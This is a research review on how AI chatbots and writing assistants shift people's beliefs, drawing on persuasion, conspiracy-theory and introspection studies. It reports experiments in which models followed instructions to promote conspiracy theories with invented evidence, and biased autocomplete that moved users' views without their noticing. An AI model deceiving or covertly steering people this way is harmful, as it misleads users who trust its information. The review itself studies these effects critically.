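Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore wouldn't stop a determined propagandist, who could use a small model instead. But the scorer depended on tens of thousands of conversations in which researchers had measured people's opinions before and after, and few groups have such data.

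Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, or tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on nine other details, such as age, gender and party. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

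Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found no clear advantage for personalised messages over generic ones. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). Some participants read either a generic message or one written for them personally. Others had a six-turn exchange in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that prompts people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted that the generic message would be the weakest and the interview the strongest. All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the interactive ones did not clearly beat the generic message either.

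The two studies' findings on conversation may be compatible. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of two points or more. In the British study, conversation increased the effect of a written message by about half. If it did the same for a message worth three points, the gain would be about 1.5 points, too small for the American experiments to detect reliably. Those experiments would almost certainly have missed a gain of 0.43 points from personalisation as well, so the precise estimate from the British study is the better guide. The effect of personalisation is still unsettled, though, because other researchers cited by Argyle and colleagues found significant benefits from messages that a language model had personalised.

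Tailoring an argument to the person may still matter, even though giving a chatbot personal data makes it only slightly more persuasive. A chatbot without a profile of the participant can still read what he writes and answer his particular objection. The experiments measured what a profile adds to that, and apparently a person's age and party add little once he has explained what he thinks.

### Information density and accuracy

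Each model in the British study also received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instructions were only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to present facts and evidence worked best, making the models 27% more persuasive than the basic instructions did. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic instructions, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Emphasizing facts and evidence may not help every newer model, since Chen and colleagues found that instructions to do so made GPT-5 much less persuasive.

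To find out why the information instructions worked, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all chatbot versions, and 75% among commercial models. This fits the later contests with debaters, in which the AI lost its lead when researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed.

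However, the researchers assigned the chatbots' instructions but did not control how many claims they made. A chatbot instructed to use evidence may also stay closer to the subject and answer objections more directly than one instructed to tell stories. The number of claims could therefore partly reflect good argument rather than cause the persuasion.

Most of the claims were accurate. A language model with web access rated them from 0 to 100, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Of the newer GPT-4o's claims, 62% were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older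 release's, and choosing the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (about 30%) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

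The falsehoods don't seem to be what made these chatbots persuasive. The researchers told one large open model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of reliable ones.

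The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also doesn't hold for every method. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models more or less persuasive.

### What moves people who believe conspiracy theories

Political opinions depend partly on values, so when they change, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to evidence. Conspiracy theories are factual claims, but researchers long assumed that evidence would do little to change believers' minds because the beliefs meet a psychological need. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this assumption. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI model argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two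 experiments, which are unusually large effects for this kind of intervention.

The changes lasted at least two months, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. Costello told the magazine that the chatbot could quickly rebut exactly what the person had said. Someone arguing with an uncle at Thanksgiving can't do that on the spot and has to send him a long email afterwards.

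The dialogues differed from earlier attempts in several ways, so it wasn't clear which difference mattered. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time. They recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, with average confidence just over 80 out of 100. Participants talked with GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second.

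| Version | Model | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participants told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
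| Original dialogue | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| Single message tailored to the person's belief | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the AI still told people that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. The ban removed facts, sources and precise reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them had made the AI more persuasive.

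A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. As in the British study, conversation seems to help, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it. The effect doesn't depend much on deference to a machine either. It was still about 11 points among people with low trust in AI, and in a 2025 experiment the paper cites, belief fell about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

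Most comparisons in the GPT-4 experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the original effect. The results therefore show that friendliness, apparent neutrality and length aren't essential, but each could still contribute modestly.

*Just the Facts* also casts doubt on whether more claims mean more persuasion. In both experiments, conversations with a larger number of specific factual claims did not change beliefs more. The shorter replies contained 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At the British study's rate of 0.30 points a claim, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points, but the plausible range for the shorter version runs from 1.5 points worse than the original to 6.9 points better. The two research teams counted claims somewhat differently, and a chatbot may offer more facts to people who resist, which would hide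 some of the benefit of adding facts. Still, the results suggest that a few facts that answer a person's reasons can persuade as well as a long list.

The kind of claim seemed to matter more. Belief fell further in conversations with a larger share of reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. It fell less where the AI made more moral and political judgements. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign the kinds of claim the AI made.

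Participants' explanations support this. After the GPT-4 conversations, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked the others why they had not been persuaded. A language model sorted the 1,058 usable answers from the versions that allowed evidence. Persuaded participants mostly named facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own beliefs. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness, and some liked its patience or politeness. Unpersuaded participants complained of shallow answers, missing sources or bias toward the official story, and some said they had already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them.

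These answers are self-reports, and people asked why they changed their minds may prefer to credit good evidence. But the answers did vary with what the AI did. Across all participants, including those whose belief had not fallen, 34.5% praised the AI's evidence or logic when it was free to use them, compared with 5.2% when it wasn't. People seem to notice whether a chatbot offers what looks like evidence, but their answers can't show whether they would notice false evidence.

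### Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

If people are persuaded mainly by facts, true claims might prevail in the long run, since they usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. This possible truth advantage is how much more persuasive true claims are than false ones argued with equal effort. The counterargument is that a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade, since a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing and the listener can rarely check it during a conversation.

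The researchers who showed in a 2024 study that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories had also warned that it might talk people into them, according to MIT Sloan. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. In three of the four experiments, the chatbots were allowed to invent evidence. There was no control group, but in studies of this kind, people who talk about something else barely change their belief.

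The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards did almost nothing to prevent this.

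In the first experiment, large changes in belief more often favoured the truth, a difference the averages don't show. Among people who heard arguments against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for the theory made many people slightly more confident in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to largely give it up.

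People also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and found it more informative and collaborative. They considered both equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that promoted the theory may have pleased them by agreeing with them, as sycophantic chatbots do. Ratings were similar for ordinary GPT-4o, though the difference in trust was no longer statistically clear. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, ratings favoured the chatbot that argued against the theory. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, so the preference for the misleading chatbot is well supported only for GPT-4o.

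People who trusted AI more at the outset shifted their views further toward the chatbot's position, whether it was accurate or misleading. Frequent users of AI shifted less, and political views and age made no reliable difference.

### Correction, accuracy instructions and refusal

Correcting the false claims worked well. After the misleading conversation, participants learned that the chatbot might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of the model went through the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

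A correction this good would be hard to arrange outside an experiment, because it came immediately, while people were still paying attention, and from a model that had the whole earlier conversation and the misleading chatbot's instructions. People who use a misleading chatbot elsewhere will rarely get any correction.

A more practical protection is to keep the chatbot from making false claims. In the third experiment, GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whichever side it argued. When it promoted conspiracy theories, 5.9% of its claims were plainly false, compared with 22.8% for ordinary GPT-4o. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11.0. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to promote the theory, often because it began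 listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. This explains part of the drop, but promotion also lost about a third of its effect in the conversations where the model followed its instructions.

So truth had an advantage in this experiment because of the rule imposed on the chatbot, not because listeners had become better judges. When the same rule applied to both sides, the side with better evidence had more material it could use. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, although they finalized the new instruction before collecting data.

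The rule didn't remove the effect entirely, because a chatbot can still mislead with true statements (known as paltering), as in the one-sided case for a congestion charge. Even in the first two experiments, most of the promoting chatbots' claims were accurate. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An instruction to be accurate therefore needs to cover the overall impression as well as the individual claims.

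The fourth experiment tested newer models with their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to convince people of the theory and argued against it, and it refused outright in about 16% of conversations. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. The other three models complied and had large effects. Claude raised belief the most, though the share of its claims that were false was about half that of Grok or Gemini, which again suggests that a chatbot can mislead people without lying constantly. When arguing against the theories, the three models lowered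 belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude and Grok moved people slightly further toward the theories than away from them, and Gemini did the reverse, so the newer models show no consistent truth advantage either.

These results also changed what the researchers emphasised. The first version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January 2026 and covered only the three experiments with GPT-4o. Its main message was that AI promotes falsehood as effectively as truth and that OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it. The July version keeps the finding about average beliefs but adds GPT-5.2 as evidence that a capable commercial model can resist instructions to promote falsehoods. Three of the four newer models didn't resist, so the protection depends on each company's choices.

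### Believing a theory and passing it on

Truth did have a clear advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would publish a supporting post by just under nine points, and either rise could be due to chance.

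The difference remained among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, falsehoods people pick up from chatbots may spread less than the changes in belief imply. However, nobody published anything, and people can act on a false belief without posting about it.

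## Why people can be influenced and believe they only reasoned

People who changed their minds about a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot mostly said that its evidence and logic had persuaded them. They may have been right, but psychologists have long had reasons to doubt such explanations. Together, those reasons support the idea that someone can be steered and still sincerely believe that they only reasoned.

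The argument has four premises. People have little insight into what causes their own judgements. After changing their minds, they remember their earlier view as closer to the new one than it was. They see bias in other people more readily than in themselves. And when a persuader gives people reasons, they later cite those reasons to explain why they agreed. Most of the classic experiments are decades older than chatbots, and critics have raised serious objections to them.

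### Poor access to the causes of a judgement

In an experiment disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and similar studies to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and that they explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would.

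A study of a job application tested this idea more fully. Women read a long file about an applicant for a post as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her in four ways and then rated how much each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

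| Judgement of the applicant | Match between readers' reports and the real effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it just as well (0.98). On the other judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than a guess by someone who knows just the general situation.

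Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also reanalysed the job application study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Each correlation in the table is based on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that people in the stockings study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed because researchers cited it constantly but no research programme was continuing its work.

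Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to correctly identify what influenced them when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. An argument in a conversation usually meets both conditions, so someone who says a chatbot's evidence changed his mind may well be right. His report is less reliable for influences that don't look like reasons, such as the order of the chatbot's points or its friendliness.

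### Remembering the old view as the new one

People can fail to notice that their opinion has changed because they misremember what they used to think. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), which Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write shifted towards the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students reported their new opinion as the old one, while a control group remembered accurately.

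Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same thing after open persuasion. They asked high school students about 30 social issues, including busing children to schools in other areas to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing discussed it in groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently against them. Most of the supporters ended up opposed to busing, and opponents became much less opposed.

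The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters remembered having been opposed, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered being. Nobody said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, repeated the test with written evidence. They selected students with firm beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and had them read a one-sided review of the research six to 11 weeks later. On a nine-point scale, where 1 is the firmest belief, this is what happened to students who read a text against their view:

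| Experiment | Students in the whole experiment | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as they remembered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With timed reading on a screen | 128 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| With a printed text and freedom to take notes | 117 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

In both experiments, the belief people remembered holding was about three-quarters of the way from their old belief to their new one. Careful reading didn't seem to help. In the first experiment, students who recognised more of the text's sentences or answered more questions about it were no better at remembering what they used to believe.

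Part of this is ordinary forgetting. Few people can recall a number they circled two months ago, and if they assume their opinions are stable, their current view is a sensible guess at their earlier one. Wolfe and Williams cite a theory by the psychologist Michael Ross that explains the errors this way. Wolfe and Williams had also chosen students with strong views, whose later answers would probably have drifted towards the middle anyway. Students who read a text that agreed with them also remembered their original belief as more moderate than it had been, though only by about 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 or 1.4 for the others.

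The effect may also depend on the topic. Wood (1980) proposed that people sometimes form an attitude from cues around them and their own recent behaviour, and sometimes from memories of what they already know. If so, they should remember their old view better on topics they have thought about for years. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because most of their students had no children and were unlikely to feel committed to a view on it.

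The long delays also make these experiments a poor guide to a single conversation with a chatbot. Someone who rates a policy at 30, chats for ten minutes and then rates it at 45 can probably remember the 30. The experiments apply better to someone who has discussed politics with a chatbot for months and never wrote down their original views.

### Bias in others and in oneself

People mostly think they are harder to influence than others, so they don't make up for their poor self-knowledge. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. The gap was smaller when the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates, 5.05 against 5.85. Travellers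 at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than the other travellers there.

The students admitted to some failings, rating themselves at least as likely as their classmates to procrastinate or fear public speaking. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people notice such failings in themselves, but most biases leave no signs they could notice. In a later review, Pronin (2007) identified two causes of the blind spot besides a general wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias and treat finding none as strong evidence that they are unbiased, even though bias tends to work unconsciously. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased.

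If that is right, introspection is a bad way to find out whether a chatbot has influenced you, because you will find only the reasons you remember.

Another explanation is vanity. Hagá (2018), in *Bias Blind Spot Across Childhood*, notes that the bias blind spot resembles other forms of self-flattery, although researchers have concentrated on different explanations. The original surveys couldn't easily separate vanity from a failure to notice one's own biases, because the biases people are least likely to notice in themselves were mostly also the least flattering.

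*Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reports three preregistered studies, with 969 people in total, that repeated two of the original experiments. The blind spot appeared again, with a gap of about one standard deviation, but this time people also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a public record of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed. Vanity probably accounts for part of the blind spot, but the gap for biases was about three times as large as the gap for shortcomings.

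The Stanford students also rated their own bias just above the midpoint, which the researchers had labelled "somewhat". So they admitted to a fair amount of bias but thought others had more.

In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a similar pattern for media messages. In third-person perception, people believe that a message influences others more than it influences them. This gap alone doesn't show that people underestimate their own susceptibility, because they might judge themselves correctly and overestimate the message's influence on others. To tell which is true, researchers need to measure how much the message influenced the people who gave the ratings.

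### Reasons supplied by the persuader

People who explain a change of mind by looking for plausible causes will find many in a conversation full of arguments. This is more an inference than an experimental finding, but two older studies support it.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the emotional impact. They gave it the credit because vivid writing seems like the sort of thing that moves readers, though they may also have thought the researchers expected them to say yes. Someone who talks to a chatbot might similarly credit a striking statistic with persuading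 them, even if it made no difference.

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices, to test whether the prices would act as anchors and pull valuations towards them. According to Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, the asking price influenced the agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as it influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

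Requarth concludes that experience had only given the agents a more convincing story about why they weren't biased. But the agents may have known that the price had influenced them and denied it, since they presumably had a professional reputation to protect and the students didn't. Using an asking price isn't necessarily a mistake, because it usually contains some information, but denying its influence is harder to defend.

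A chatbot could put an amateur in the same position as the agents. Someone who has just read 20 facts about congestion charges can give many respectable reasons for supporting one, even if those reasons aren't what persuaded him. Requarth adds that an AI can influence people before it suggests anything specific, because its comments affect which problems seem worth thinking about. A scientist who asks a chatbot for feedback on a grant proposal can reject every change it suggests and still end up working on different questions.

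But most people learn most things by getting reasons from someone else. A student who accepts a theorem because her teacher proved it will explain her belief by repeating the proof, and nobody would call that an illusion. In the conspiracy experiments, forbidding the chatbot to use evidence and reasoning removed most of its effect, so the participants who credited evidence were probably right about what had persuaded them. Someone persuaded by good evidence is right to say that they reasoned. Getting reasons from someone else becomes a problem only when the reasons mislead a person even though each one is sound.

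### Five true facts out of ten

Suppose a woman has no idea whether a congestion charge would help or hurt her city's shops, so she puts the chance that it would help at 50%. Ten facts bear on the question, all of them true and none overlapping. Five support each side, and each fact doubles the odds in favour of its side.

At 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. To take account of a new fact, she multiplies the odds by how much more likely that fact would be if the charge helped than if it hurt. That number is 2 for a favourable fact and ½ for an unfavourable one. If a chatbot shows her only the five favourable facts, she calculates

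1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

and the odds become 32 to 1, which is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. The five unfavourable facts would halve the odds five times and take her back to 1 to 1. All ten facts together leave her at 50%.

She could confirm that each of the five facts is true and relevant, and she has given each one the right weight. Her mistake was to treat them as a fair sample of the evidence, and she could not have discovered this from the facts themselves. If a friend asks why she supports the charge, she can honestly reply that she checked the evidence and found it strongly in favor.

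The calculation changes if she knows how the chatbot chose its facts. She must then compare how likely it was to show her five favourable facts if the charge would help with how likely it was to do so if the charge would hurt. Suppose any given fact has a two-in-three chance of pointing to the correct answer, which is one way for each fact to double the odds.

| How the chatbot chose the five favourable facts | What she should believe |
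|---|---|
| Drew five facts at random, and all happened to be favourable | 97% |
| Looked through ten facts for five favourable ones, then stopped | 81% |
| Looked through ten facts and showed every favourable one | 50% |
| Looked through a hundred facts for five favourable ones, then stopped | 50% |

If the chatbot showed her every favourable fact it had, she can work out that the other five were unfavourable, but if it stopped at five, she can't tell what the rest were like. Even then, finding five is modest evidence that the charge would help, because the chatbot would have found at least five favourable facts 92% of the time if the charge would help and only 21% of the time if it would hurt. With a hundred facts to search, it would almost certainly find five either way, so finding them would be almost no evidence.

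Real facts overlap, and nobody can measure their strength this exactly. On most political questions, though, a large language model has far more than ten facts to choose from. A handful of true points from a chatbot arguing for one side should therefore count for very little until the user has seen the other side's case. Knowing that the chatbot selected its facts corrects her overconfidence, but she still needs the missing facts to judge whether the charge is a good idea.

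People don't necessarily make this correction even when they have the information. Wolfe and Williams told their students that the text would present evidence on one side, yet those who read a text against their view still moved by nearly two points out of nine. Some movement was reasonable, since most of them had probably never read any research on spanking. All the students received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it made them more cautious.

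### Vigilance and resistance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are vigilant rather than gullible. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge whether the arguments are good, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. He thinks that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds, and that people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. The tiny effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion fits his account.

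However, vigilance only helps if there is something to detect. The five facts about the congestion charge are plausible, and the reasoning from them is sound. If the chatbot presents itself as neutral, the woman has no obvious reason to suspect its motives. Mercier also expects good arguments to change people's minds, so a vigilant person should be among those who move to 97%. His case is strong against the claim that chatbots can make people believe anything, but much weaker against the problem of selected evidence.

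Some people are vigilant in their conversations with chatbots. Wardle, Brown and Scales analyzed the published dialogues from the 2024 conspiracy experiments and discuss them in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026). Resistance was central among the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as if it were a gullible person, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was less willing than the chatbot to trust official government sources.

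These people noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and considered where its information came from, as Mercier would predict. But they were defending conspiracy theories, so their suspicion probably led many of them to reject accurate information. The quotations also can't show how common such resistance was, and people may have been voicing a doubt they already had rather than explaining why they didn't change their minds.

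Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should find out what people assume about a chatbot before it tries to persuade them. Some may think it draws on all available knowledge, while others expect political bias. In the congestion charge example, someone who thinks the chatbot has surveyed everything would treat its five facts as a fair sample, while someone who suspects bias would discount them, whether or not the chatbot is biased.

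### What the argument establishes

Selected evidence can mislead even people who introspect accurately. A woman with perfect insight into her own mind would still end up at 97% if she wrongly believed that the chatbot had given her a fair sample. Even if every criticism of Nisbett and Wilson is right, a person can reason well from true facts, describe that reasoning accurately and still hold a belief that someone else chose for them.

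The psychological findings help explain why such a person might not become suspicious later. A jump from 50% to 97% after one conversation ought to seem odd. But if her memory eventually shifted as much as those of Wolfe and Williams's students, she would recall having started at about 85%, and the jump would seem small. She might then look for signs of influence, find five good reasons, and conclude that only other people need to worry about chatbots.

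People can sincerely feel that they reasoned their way to a view even when someone selected the facts for them, so the feeling is weak evidence that the influence was fair. It isn't evidence of manipulation either, since people also have it after learning from a balanced account. This argument doesn't establish how often AI influences people without their noticing, or how much. To find out, researchers have to compare the influence people report with the influence measured in the same experiment.

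## Whether people notice AI's influence on them

Comparing reported influence with measured influence is hard because people report what happened to them, while an experiment measures only the average change in a group. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot and score ten points higher on average than a control group, and 60 of them say it had no effect on them. If everyone moved by ten points, all 60 are wrong, but if 40 people moved by 25 points and the others didn't move at all, all 60 could be right.

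Researchers can still detect an error in the group's average estimate. If the chatbot moved people by a measured average of ten points, but all 100 people are asked how far it moved them and their answers average three, the group has underestimated the influence by seven points, although researchers can't tell which members did so. To test for third-person perception, researchers could also ask people how far the chatbot moved the others, and compare both estimates with the measured ten points.

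Most researchers ask simpler questions and report that participants were "unaware". This can mean that people missed a bias in the AI's writing, denied being influenced, or underestimated how much they were influenced. A missed bias is the easiest to establish because the researchers put it there and know what people should have seen. But people can miss a bias without being influenced by it, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion in Kalla's stealth experiment changed opinions very little.

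### Biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested AI influence without conversation. They asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. GPT-3's suggestions tended to switch to the writer's side when the writer argued firmly against the assigned view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

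*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used an AI writing assistant that favored one view were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph agreeing with that view. They were also more likely to express it in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, because the assistant makes one view easier to put into words than the other without arguing for it. They point out that a model could have such a leaning by accident, without its developers knowing.

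To find out whether people had noticed, the researchers asked how much they agreed with two statements. The first, that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", tests whether people missed the bias. The second, that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", tests whether they deny being influenced. Neither measures how large the influence was. The answers are also harder to interpret because each statement combines two claims. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and an assistant can inspire an argument without changing anyone's mind.

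The same laboratory at Cornell followed with a much larger project. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, whether schools should use standardised tests, and whether felons should be allowed to vote. If someone began with "In my view," the AI assistant might add that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

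Afterwards, participants gave their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that those who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't. This is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which is in the same range as the effects of chatbots that openly argue for a policy. Digital Watch's news summary, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, adds that the effect was consistent across topics and political leanings.

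About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that most were unaware of both the bias and its influence on them. The evidence that people missed the bias is strong, because the researchers had deliberately made the suggestions one-sided. The evidence that people were wrong about whether their opinions had changed is weaker. The average shift would be the same if a quarter of them had moved by two points and the rest had not moved at all, in which case three-quarters could truthfully say that the assistant had not changed their opinions.

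People who have adopted the AI's view may find its suggestions balanced because they now agree with them. People usually consider a summary of an issue fair if it reaches roughly their own conclusion. A participant who would have noticed the slant before writing the essay might therefore miss it afterwards. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the suggestions before they start writing.

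### Why writing with an assistant changes opinions

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the suggestions influenced people by giving them good arguments they hadn't thought of. They showed some participants the same suggestions as static text, and the writing assistant had a stronger influence than the text. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also reported that the extra information in the suggestions did not fully explain the effect.

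Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people working the AI's views into their own essays. Psychologists have long known that writing in favour of a position can shift the writer towards it, as happened to the students in Bem and McConnell's experiment. Those students knew they were defending a view they disagreed with, whereas a person who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete tool may see it as a quicker way to type.

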